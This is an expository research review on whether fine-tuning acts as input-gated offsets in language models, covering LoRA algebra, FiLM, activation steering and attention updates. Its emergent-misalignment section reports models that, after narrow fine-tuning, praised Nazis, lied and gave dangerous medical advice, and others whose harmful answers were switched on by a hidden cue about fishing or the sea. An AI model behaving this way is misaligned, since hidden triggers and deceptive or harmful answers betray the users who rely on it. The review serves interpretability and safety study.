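# Do Fine-Tuned Behaviors Act as Input-Gated Offsets Inside a Language Model?

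## How fine-tuning changes a network, and what the hypothesis claims

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, give the assistant a particular tone, or make it better at law or medicine. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers (billions in a large model) that determine its output for a given input. It is hard to tell from the adjusted weights what the network has learned, and even harder to tell which inputs will produce the new behavior.

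A fairly simple hypothesis would make both questions easier to answer. On this view, much of the effect of fine-tuning amounts to adding one fixed vector to the network's internal state, with a strength that depends on the input. The vector determines what the behavior is, while its strength on a given input determines whether the behavior appears there. Evidence about the vector settles little about its strength, and vice versa.

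### Hidden states and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and the list for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per token.

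Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Adila and Cooper's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* writes this as two steps. A layer first adds the output of its attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of its MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. A vector added at layer 20 stays in the sum unless something later cancels it, and every layer above can respond to it.

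Researchers can change a model's behavior without changing its weights by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to the hidden state while the model runs. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives the operation as Wh + b + mv, where h is the layer's input, W and b are the layer's existing weights and bias (a constant the layer adds whatever the input), v is the chosen direction and m is its strength. The paper notes that adding mv amounts to changing the bias, and that the method assumes that abstract concepts correspond roughly to directions, or small groups of directions, in the space of hidden states.

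### From a weight change to a gate and an offset

In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper alternative, now very common. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x, the output of the matrix becomes

h = W₀x + BAx

A fixed scaling factor, omitted here, multiplies the last term. The rank of the adapter is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough for GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. With rank-4 adapters on two kinds of matrix, the file that stores a fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

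Take rank 1. B is then a single column, the vector *b*, and A is a single row, the vector *a*. Multiplying *a* by the input gives one number, the dot product *a*·*x*, and that number then multiplies *b*:

BAx = (a·x)b

In this formula, the adapter always adds a multiple of the same vector *b*, the offset. The size of the multiple depends on *a*·*x*, the gate, which is large when the input points along *a* and zero when the input is perpendicular to it. One can read the pair as an if-then rule, with *a* as the condition and *b* as the consequence. The gate is easy to observe because it is the number that passes between A and B. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) records this number on each token in a model with rank-1 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of every layer.

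An adapter of rank *r* adds a sum of such terms:

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ

Each term has a fixed direction and its own gate. The total can point anywhere in the space that the *r* offsets span, so its direction may now change from input to input. It still reduces to a single gated offset if one term is much larger than the rest, or if the gates rise and fall together. Full fine-tuning fits the same formula, since any change to a weight matrix is a sum of this kind, with up to thousands of terms. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses notation that distinguishes the change to the weights, which is a learned constant, from a change to the hidden state, which can depend on the input.

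This gate is linear, so it can go negative and subtract the offset. An adapter that makes a model reckless on some inputs could in principle make it extra cautious on others. A variant in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) prevents this by setting negative gates to zero, but ordinary LoRA does not. The gate's sign is also partly a convention. As *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) notes, flipping the signs of both *a* and *b* leaves the adapter unchanged. Doubling *a* while halving *b* also leaves it unchanged, so a gate value of 1 has no meaning until one fixes the length and sign of *b*.

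Finally, an adapter's effect on the residual stream depends on where the adapter sits. On a matrix that writes directly into the residual stream, *b* is the offset there as well. The adapters in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* sit one step earlier, inside the MLP. There the input sets only the magnitude of the adapter's write, but the MLP then multiplies each component by a factor that also depends on the input. The resulting change to the residual stream can therefore vary in direction, even at rank 1.

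### Three versions of the hypothesis

People who describe fine-tuning as "adding a vector" may mean quite different things. Writing Δh(x) for the change in the hidden state on input x, there are three possibilities:

- Constant offset: Δh(x) = v. The model adds the same vector at the same strength on every input.
- Gated offset: Δh(x) = g(x)v. The direction is fixed and the strength g(x) varies.
- Varying direction: Δh(x) points in different directions on different inputs, and no single vector describes it.

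Adila and Cooper describe a similar progression of steering methods, from a fixed vector to a linear function of the hidden state to a small nonlinear network. In FiLM, a network scales and shifts its own features by amounts computed from a second input, so the modulation is input-dependent by design. In a fine-tuned language model, researchers have to look for such modulation, and it may not exist.

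Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose the constant version in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, concluding that in many cases LoRA fine-tuning "essentially adds a constant steering vector". Their measurement supports a somewhat weaker claim. They took the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the vectors that an adapter added on different tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and -1 for opposite ones, so an absolute value near 1 shows only that the vectors lie along nearly the same line. Their lengths and which way they point along that line could still vary between tokens, so the result fits a gated offset as well as a constant one.

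How could an adapter produce a constant offset in the first place? BA has no bias term, and its output is zero when its input is zero. The constant has to come from something that all the inputs have in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, make this exact. If μ is the average input to the matrix and ΔW is the weight change, then

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

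The term ΔWμ is the same for every input, and the remainder averages to zero. This is provably the only way to split the change into a constant and a zero-average part. The change is therefore a constant offset when the remainder is negligible. At rank 1, the split applies only to the gate, whose average level is *a*·μ and whose variation around that level is *a*·(x − μ).

A rank-1 adapter adds a gated offset at its own matrix by construction, whatever the training data, so finding a single direction there doesn't support the hypothesis. The hypothesis can be tested on higher-rank adapters, adapters spread over many layers, and full fine-tuning, where training could have used many directions. Even at rank 1, it remains open whether the gate contributes to the behavior. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tested this in diffusion transformers rather than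 language models, comparing plain steering vectors with a LoRA of the same size, whose offset can vary with the input. The LoRA showed no detectable advantage.

A behavior can appear only on some inputs even if the offset has no gate. The layers above the offset are nonlinear and process it together with the rest of the hidden state, so a constant offset can produce the behavior on one input and have no visible effect on another. Gröger and colleagues stress this point, and Wang and colleagues found an example in which a vector added on every prompt produced behavior that depended on a cue in the prompt. The gating can therefore come from the original network rather than the fine-tuned change, and telling the two apart requires measuring the offset as well as the output.

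### Emergent misalignment and triggers

The hypothesis attracts interest mainly because narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is called emergent misalignment.

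The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. In this protocol, an answer counts as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excludes gibberish. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone is therefore not sufficient to produce the effect, and something about the implied intent changes what the model learns.

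A trigger is a cue in the input that switches on a behavior the model doesn't otherwise show. Someone may plant one deliberately, or it may arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, some answers were harmful, including some that had nothing to do with food. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

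Under the hypothesis, the insecure-code model has an offset whose gate is open for nearly all inputs, and the fish-recipe model has one whose gate is shut for most inputs. Why would training produce one kind of gate rather than the other?

### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers and two dimensions instead of several thousand. Suppose that every medical question has the hidden state (10, 1) and every other question has (10, −1). The large first coordinate represents what all questions share, such as being English text in a chat format, and the small second coordinate represents the topic. A developer fine-tunes a rank-1 adapter on bad medical advice. Assume that the offset *b* already produces bad advice when the gate is 1, so training only has to find a suitable *a*.

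Many vectors give a gate of 1 on medical questions. The shortest is the hidden state divided by its squared length, (10, 1)/101. This vector gives a gate of (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, on the other questions, so the adapter gives bad advice on those too, even though it was trained only on medical questions.

For the gate to be 1 on medical questions and 0 elsewhere, *a* must satisfy 10a₁ + a₂ = 1 and 10a₁ − a₂ = 0, which gives *a* = (0.05, 0.5). This vector puts ten times as much weight on the small topic coordinate as on the large coordinate of the hidden state, and it is about five times as long.

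| Read vector *a* | Length | Gate on medical inputs | Gate on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1)/101 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.98 |
| (1, 1)/11 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.82 |
| (0.05, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Training on medical data alone does not push *a* toward the longer solution. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to *a* is a multiple of the input x, so plain gradient descent moves *a* only along hidden states that occur in the training set. If *a* starts at zero and every training input is (10, 1), it can only move along (10, 1), and it stops at the shortest solution. The loss does not penalize a gate that opens on other topics, because the training data contains no other topics.

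In real LoRA training, *a* starts at small random values and *b* at zero, so some of the random start survives in the final gate. Most developers also use the optimizer Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. If Adam moved both coordinates by equal amounts, the result would match the middle row of the table, and the behavior would still spread at 82% strength.

If the training data also includes ordinary questions with good answers, and the loss is the gate's squared error, the gate first settles near one half on both kinds of question and only later separates them. This happens because the shared coordinate learns a hundred times as fast as the topic coordinate. Learning speed is proportional to the square of a coordinate's size, which is 10 for the shared coordinate and 1 for the topic coordinate.

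This argument assumes that real hidden states share a large common part, and some evidence supports that. Gröger and colleagues gave LoRA adapters random weights instead of training them, and found that each adapter still pushed different inputs in largely the same direction. The average cosine similarity to an adapter's own mean push was 0.84 on a set of 17 question-answering and classification tasks. Training real models can also favor the broad solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was easier to reach than narrow misalignment, on measures of efficiency and stability.

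### What the hypothesis predicts

If fine-tuned behaviors are gated offsets, and gates form roughly as in the illustration, four things should hold.

1. Training without contrasting examples spreads the behavior. The more the training inputs have in common with everything else, the wider the spread. Zhang and colleagues suggest much the same, namely that without sufficiently diverse and separable examples a model cannot learn where not to generalize. They found that fine-tuning on harmful data shifted the hidden states of unrelated test prompts in much the same directions as those of the training prompts. It took up to 128 directions to reproduce the shifts well, however, which favors a shared change over a strictly one-dimensional one.

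2. Benign examples close the gate only on inputs like themselves. The vector (0.05, 0.5) gives a gate of exactly 0 at (10, −1), where the benign examples were. At (10, 0), a kind of question that neither set covered, the gate is 0.5. At (10, −2) it is −0.5, and the model should lean away from the trained behavior.

3. The behavior returns on inputs with similar hidden states. A harmless question phrased so that its hidden state is (10, 0.6) gets a gate of 0.8, whatever it is about. For a single adapted matrix this is a matter of algebra: as *SOS-LoRA* (2026) observes, two inputs with the same projection onto A receive identical additions. Across a whole model it is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each test prompt's hidden state overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. At layer 32 of two 64-layer models, that overlap accounted for about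 84% of the variation in how closely the prompt's later shift resembled the training shifts, against 3% for random directions. At the last layer the figure was only 26%.

4. Removing the offset removes the behavior everywhere, on the training topic as well as off it. The usual tool is directional ablation, which deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. It is a blunt test, because it also deletes whatever the original model kept there. Nadaf did something close to it, removing a small subspace (a few directions, not one) throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of equal size changed nothing. The narrow behavior that the training was meant to instill disappeared too, as it should if both depend on the same directions. But three attempts to edit the misalignment out of the finished weights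 failed, so a direction that matters while the model trains may not be one that anybody can cut out afterwards.

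## FiLM: networks built with input-dependent scaling and shifting

Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) is the best-known way to build input-dependent modulation into a network. Perez, Strub and colleagues introduced it in *FiLM* (2017) as a general way for one input to control how a network processes another.

### How a FiLM layer works

Their test case was answering questions about pictures, which takes two networks. One reads the question word by word and ends with a vector that summarizes it. The other processes the image and computes a set of features, each of which responds to some visual pattern across the picture. A linear map turns the question vector into two numbers for every image feature, a scale γ and a shift β. The FiLM layer then replaces the features h with

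FiLM(h) = γ ⊙ h + β

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose one feature responds to red objects. A question about color might give it a scale of 3, which triples it, while a question about shape might give it a scale of 0, which deletes it. The shift raises or lowers the feature by the same amount everywhere in the picture. After the layer comes a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so a sufficiently negative shift can also silence a feature.

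The model had four FiLM layers with 128 features each. A question influenced the image network only by setting 512 scales and 512 shifts. Perez and colleagues trained the model on CLEVR, a set of 700,000 questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, with 28 possible answers. A typical question asks how many green objects are the same size as the green metallic block. The model answered 97.7% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 95.5% for the best earlier system without extra supervision. With all four FiLM layers removed, accuracy was 21.4%.

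### Scale against shift

The gated-offset hypothesis concerns only the shift, so it matters whether FiLM's effect comes from the shift or the scale. Perez and colleagues tested this by training new models without one or the other, and by replacing the scale or the shift in the trained model with its average over the training set, so that it no longer depended on the question.

| Test | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
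|---|---|
| Train without scaling (γ = 1) | 1.5 |
| Train without shifting (β = 0) | 0.5 |
| Average out the shift in the finished model | 1.0 |
| Average out the scale in the finished model | 65.4 |

The finished model relies almost entirely on scaling. But a model trained without scaling scored only 1.5 points lower, so shifts can carry almost all the same information when scaling is unavailable during training. This nearly meets the hypothesis's requirement that shifts be sufficient. The hypothesis also requires that training lead the model to use shifts, but the model trained with both relied mostly on scaling.

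The scale did more than switch features on or off. Many of its values were close to zero, but they ranged from −15 to 19, and 36% were negative. When Perez and colleagues restricted the scale to between 0 and 1, accuracy was 95.9%, no better than without scaling. Scaling apparently helped because it could amplify features strongly or flip their sign.

Scaling is harder to tell apart from an offset than the formula suggests. The change that a FiLM layer makes to the features is

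Δh = (γ − 1) ⊙ h + β

The first term depends on h, so in general it is not an offset. But if all the h's share a large common part μ, the term contains (γ − 1) ⊙ μ, which is the same for every h under a given γ. Hidden states in language models seem to share such a part, judging by Gröger and colleagues' random adapters. A nearly constant change measured in a fine-tuned model may therefore come from rescaling.

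FiLM differs from the hypothesis in a second way. Even with γ fixed at 1, the question network can set β to any vector. A gated offset is the special case β = g*v*, in which the condition changes only the strength. There is no particular reason to expect FiLM models to stay within that case. *DensFiLM* (2026), a model that predicts where people look in videos of crowds, learns one set of scales for each of three crowd densities. The cosine similarities between the three scale vectors lie between −0.03 and −0.10. Random vectors with that many dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, so this is weak evidence of meaningful structure, but it rules out a single shared direction with three strengths.

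Perez and colleagues trained a model on scenes in which cubes were never cyan, and it then did badly on cyan cubes. To get the scales and shifts for "How many cyan cubes are there?", they added those for cyan spheres to those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. This was possible for a third of the test questions, and accuracy on those rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. Color and shape seem to make partly separate contributions that add together, which is closer to a higher-rank adapter, with several offsets and gates, than to one gated offset.

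### Fixed scales and shifts in a random network

In FiLM the scales and shifts change with the question. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested what scales and shifts can do in image classifiers when they are the same for every input. They froze every weight at a random value and trained only the scale and shift that follow BatchNorm, a step that standardizes each feature over a batch of images.

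Training only 8,300 numbers, under half a percent of the total, brought a 110-layer network of this kind to 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set where guessing gives 10%. Training all the numbers gave 93.3%. An 866-layer network with only its scales and shifts trained reached 82%. On the thousand-class ImageNet, the best of these networks had the right label among its top five guesses 32% of the time. As a control, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature in place of the scale and shift. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower, and on ImageNet it never passed 4%. Scaling and shifting whole features evidently improves accuracy more than training the same number of scattered weights.

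Training pushed the scales for roughly a quarter to a third of the random features close to zero. Setting those scales to exactly zero left accuracy unchanged, so the network wasn't using those features. Much of the learning consisted of selecting which features to disable.

Shifts can make that choice without scaling. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that a wide enough network with frozen random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if only its biases are trained. The proof uses very negative biases to switch off every unit that isn't needed. The researchers also took one random network with 32,000 hidden units and learned a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. It did about as well as fully trained networks of the same size on all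 but one task, with 32,000 trained parameters per task instead of about 25 million.

Within a task these biases are constant offsets, so this is an extreme case of ungated offsets producing behavior that depends on the input. But the results are weaker evidence about a single offset in a language model, because Frankle and colleagues adjusted every feature at every layer, and the proof by Williams and colleagues requires extremely wide networks.

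### Gating against forgetting

A network trained on one task after another usually loses the ability to do the earlier ones, because new training overwrites the weights those tasks relied on. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, tried to prevent this by assigning each task its own part of the network. For each task, they picked a random 80% of the hidden units and multiplied their activity by zero during both training and testing.

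They trained the network on 100 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and on 100 sets of ten ImageNet classes, all of which shared the same ten output units. They combined gating with stabilization, a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. As a milder alternative to gating, they also tried an extra input that identifies the task and, through trainable weights, adds a task-specific vector to each hidden layer's input.

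| Method | Mean accuracy, 100 digit tasks | Mean accuracy, 100 ImageNet tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| Stabilization alone | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| Stabilization and added task vector | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| Stabilization and gating | 95.4% | 50.7% |

The added task vector is a shift without a scale, like FiLM with γ = 1. It recovered more than half of the improvement that gating added to stabilization on the digits, and about four fifths on ImageNet. Part of gating's remaining advantage comes from its effect on training rather than on what the network computes. A silenced unit passes no training signal, so its weights don't change. With 80% of units off, each task leaves 96% of the weights between the two hidden layers unchanged. An added vector protects weights only where it happens to push units below the ReLU's threshold.

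Ordinary training can produce that use of an added vector. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a network that learned two tasks from mixed examples, with an input indicating which task applied. The weights from that input learned to push some hidden units above the threshold on one task and below it on the other, so each task had its own units. When the tasks came one after the other, the researchers set opposite task weights by hand, and the network then retained the first task while learning the second. Gradient descent therefore produced gated shifts here, but only with a task label and mixed examples of both tasks.

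### Conditional activation steering

A language model's hidden state carries no such label. Can a gate read the condition from the state itself? Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, showed that it can, at least for a gate built by hand. Their method, CAST, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It changes no weights and uses two vectors: a condition vector *c*, which detects a kind of prompt, and a behavior vector *v*, which makes the model refuse. The hidden state becomes

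h + f(h) α*v*

where α is a fixed strength and f(h) is either 1 or 0.

Lee and colleagues got *v* by pairing 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and 100 of compliant answers, then taking the main direction that separates the two sets of hidden states. They got *c* the same way from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. The gate compares the hidden state *h* with its projection onto *c*. In its basic form, this comparison equals the absolute cosine similarity between *h* and *c*, so it ignores the length of *h* and whether *h* points toward or away from *c*. If the value falls on the chosen side of a threshold, the model adds *v* for the rest of the answer.

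A search over the training prompts determines the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate opens when the similarity at layer 7 is *below* 0.048. Calling *c* a "harmfulness direction" would therefore be misleading, because harmful prompts align with it less than other prompts do.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. Adding *v* without a gate raised refusals on both sets. With the gate, the increase was almost entirely on the harmful set:

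| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, whose developers trained it to refuse, turned down 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. So one direction with a gate can match the selectivity of safety training on this test. The test is fairly easy, because the harmless prompts were everyday instructions rather than innocent questions that sound dangerous.

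Selectivity got worse when the categories were closer in meaning. Lee and colleagues also reversed the gate, so that a model would answer only one category of prompt and refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech, which is unlike the other categories, than for legal questions, which resemble several of them. A gated offset should behave this way, because similar prompts have similar hidden states, which are harder to separate with a single threshold.

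Letting the gate vary continuously can also make a large difference. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compares steering at a constant strength with steering at a strength computed from the input. Averaged over nine settings, steering toward truthfulness scored 46.1 with constant strength and 72.9 with computed strength, and steering toward deception scored 46.9 and 88.2. For both behaviors, constant steering scored zero in one setting and above 70 in others. The earlier finding that input-dependence brought no detectable benefit in diffusion transformers evidently does not hold everywhere.

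### Learned modulation in recent models

*FiLM-Coordinated Dual-Branch Transformer for Global-Local Dependency Modeling in Language Modeling* (Zhou, Ling and Dai, 2026) puts FiLM inside a small language model. Each of the model's four layers has two branches, one attending to the whole text and the other to nearby tokens, and each branch computes scales and shifts for the other. The scales and shifts therefore depend on the text the model is already processing, which makes this model much closer to a fine-tuned model than a network conditioned on a separate question is.

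The learned scaling differs by layer and by input. Its average size is about 0.52 in the first layer and 0.65 in the last, and it is 0.607 on repetitive text and 0.653 on code. A large part of the scaling is therefore always present, and its size differs by only about 8% between kinds of text. An average can hide changes in which features the model scales, so the modulation may be more selective than this suggests. It is also uncertain how much the modulation helps. The modulated model beat plain models of the same width, but a wider plain model with about as many parameters had a slightly lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), 3.52 against 3.58.

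A gate may also follow a sensible pattern without improving performance much. In *Looking to Learn*, Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model with a gate that decides how much each token draws on the image. The gate gave the image more weight for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. Yet a version without the gate scored slightly higher on both a grammar test (74.7% against 74.3%) and questions about images (50.6% against 50.0%). Researchers who find an interpretable gate in a fine-tuned model still need to show that holding the gate fixed changes the behavior.

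López, Kesiraju and Luque (2026), in *FiLM-Based Speaker Conditioning of a SpeechLLM for Pathological Speech Recognition*, compared designed modulation directly with fine-tuning. They adapted a speech model to people whose illness affects their speech. Their FiLM layers take a vector describing the speaker's voice and include an explicit gate between 0 and 1, while the original weights stay frozen. For healthy speakers they replace the voice vector with zeros, which is meant to leave the model exactly as it was. (Strictly, it does so only if the bias terms in the network that computes the scales and shifts keep their starting values, because a zero input does not remove them.)

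On English recordings, the original model got 25.2% of words wrong, the FiLM version 23.2%, and a LoRA adapter on the whole model 12.7%. But the LoRA model, trained only to transcribe, got 8.4% of multiple-choice questions about the speakers right, because it no longer followed the instruction to pick an option. The original model got 52.7% right and the FiLM version 59.3%. Full fine-tuning also kept the skill, at 60.9%, so the designed gate may not be why the FiLM version did. López and colleagues trained the LoRA adapter for more passes and at a learning rate 30 times higher than in full fine-tuning, which could explain its low score as well as the lack of a gate could.

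### What carries over to fine-tuned language models

Two findings carry over fairly safely. Shifts alone can control complicated behavior, and a simple gate can use a language model's hidden state to tell some kinds of prompt apart. A rank-1 adapter has the two vectors CAST needs, one to read the hidden state and one to write to it, but its gate scales linearly instead of switching on or off.

None of this shows that fine-tuning produces gated offsets. Lee and colleagues added theirs by hand, and Perez and colleagues' model mostly used scaling even though it could also shift. Fine-tuning can also change attention or the features themselves, and the training loss doesn't favor solutions that are easy to describe.

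Fine-tuned language models also differ from these networks in how they get the condition. In the original FiLM, a separate network processes the question, and Masse and colleagues tell their network which task it is doing. They acknowledge that their method cannot identify the task by itself. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that such methods often assume the task is known, and that inferring it has proved difficult. López and colleagues also need to know beforehand whether a speaker is ill. A fine-tuned language model has to infer the condition from the prompt, and its training data may include no cases where the condition is absent.

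It must also compute its gates from the very state that they modify. In the original FiLM, nothing that happens in the image network can alter the question vector, so all the scales and shifts are settled before the image is processed. Suppose instead that a language model has two rank-1 adapters, and that the first adds g₁*b*₁ to the residual stream. If one ignores the layers in between, the gate of the second is

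g₂ = *a*₂·(x + g₁*b*₁) = *a*₂·x + g₁(*a*₂·*b*₁)

The last term is the first offset's effect on the second gate. A weak response early in the network opens the later gate further if *a*₂ and *b*₁ point in similar directions, and closes it if they point in opposite directions. This feedback can also occur from token to token, since whatever the model writes becomes part of its input. A gate that is wide open halfway through a harmful answer may therefore be responding to the answer so far, so measuring the prompt's contribution requires gate values from the prompt itself, before the model has written anything.

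## When a weight change is equivalent to an added vector

In an attention module, a rank-1 adapter's contribution to the residual stream depends on which of four matrices it changes. The query and key matrices give each token a query vector and a key vector, and the score for how well token i's query matches token j's key determines how much i draws on j. The value matrix determines what i receives from j, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream.

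### Rank-one changes to attention

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, works this out for linear attention, a simplified version that uses the scores directly as weights. Ordinary attention first passes them through softmax, a function that makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. In linear attention, a single layer with inputs x_j, queries q_i and keys k_j gives token i the output

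W_O Σⱼ (q_i·k_j) W_V x_j

where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. Suppose that fine-tuning makes a rank-one change to W_V, so that each token's value grows by (*a*·x_j)*b*. The scores do not involve W_V, so the output changes by

[Σⱼ (q_i·k_j)(*a*·x_j)] W_O*b*

The bracket is a single number, so this is a gated offset along W_O*b*. The gate sums over the whole context, so a word early in the prompt can open the gate for a much later token. A rank-one change to W_O works the same way, with *b* as the direction. The paper proves that such changes keep every shift on one line, regardless of the data.

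A rank-one change to the query matrix adds (*a*·x_i)*b* to token i's query instead. With W_K as the key matrix, the output then changes by

(*a*·x_i) W_O W_V (Σⱼ x_j x_jᵀ) W_Kᵀ*b*

The number *a*·x_i is still a gate, but the direction of the shift now also depends on the matrix in parentheses, which describes how features occur together in the context. Prompts with different contents therefore generally get shifts in different directions. The same is true of a change to the key matrix. The direction hardly varies across prompts with similar statistics, so a query change can look like steering on one kind of text and not on another.

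The paper's experiments are consistent with this. Shifts from value and output updates lay on exactly one line, while those from query and key updates spread over more directions and required larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behavior. When all four matrices could change, the query and key updates contributed meaningfully, and the combined effect was not the sum of the separate effects. One reason is that if the attention weights change by Δα and the values by Δv, their product contains a term ΔαΔv that neither change produces alone.

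The value result also holds for softmax attention, because softmax weights don't depend on W_V either, but it requires a single attention head. Real language models split attention into many heads with separate scores, as in the general formula from *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026). A rank-one change to W_V can then write a different direction through each head, each with its own gate, so the total need not stay on one line. A rank-one change to the output matrix still writes one direction, because that matrix acts after the heads have been joined. Both results apply only to the output of the changed attention module and assume that everything below it is unchanged.

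Softmax further restricts the effect of query and key changes. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out that these changes alter only the weights in an average of the existing values. If all the values in a context lie on one line, the output stays on that line however the queries and keys change. Fine-tuning only these two matrices can therefore change how much a layer attends to each token, but the layer's output is still a weighted average of the tokens' existing values.

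Jafari and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on all four matrices at every layer and compared the average shift for each concept with an ordinary steering vector for the same concept. The agreement varied by concept. Because each comparison used one particular vector, a poor match leaves open whether some other fixed direction would fit.

### The first-order equivalence

Attention is only half of a layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, also from ICML 2026, compares weight changes with added vectors in the MLP. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated MLP:

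GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Each internal unit computes two numbers from the hidden state h, one using W_g and one using W_u. It applies φ to the first and multiplies the result by the second. φ is close to zero for strongly negative numbers and leaves strongly positive ones nearly unchanged, so every unit has its own gate even before fine-tuning. W_d then maps the units' outputs back to the width of the residual stream.

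If one adds a small vector Δh to the MLP's input, the output changes by approximately

W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

If one makes small changes to the weights instead, it changes by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

where m is the list of the units' original outputs. Both approximations are first-order: they drop terms that involve products of two small changes. The two brackets are equal if W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h. A single Δh has to satisfy both equations, which may be impossible. There is also the extra term (ΔW_d)m, which a vector added before the MLP can match only as far as the MLP's existing response allows. A vector added after the MLP can supply it directly.

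The required Δh depends on h, so a weight change is equivalent to a shift that may differ on every input. This equivalence alone supports neither a constant offset nor a gated one. The interesting question is how simple the shift can be, because the equivalence is trivial if the shift can be anything at all. Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original hidden states always reproduces the fine-tuned model.

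### Where to add the vector

The paper recommends adding the shift after the whole block, once the layer has added the outputs of both attention and the MLP to the residual stream. For a constant vector, this is the same as adding it to the MLP's output just beforehand, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The position matters only when the shift depends on the adapter's input, which is the MLP's output in the earlier position and the full residual stream in the later one. Adila and Cooper give the extreme example of W_d = 0, where the MLP's output is zero on every input. An adapter that takes this output as its input can add only a constant vector, while one placed after the block can still respond to the model's input.

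As evidence that this matters, the paper reports that the MLP's output is only 40–70% as large as the block's output in a small Llama model. It concludes that steering after the MLP misses at least 30% of the change from fine-tuning. This inference is loose because the size of an output doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changed it.

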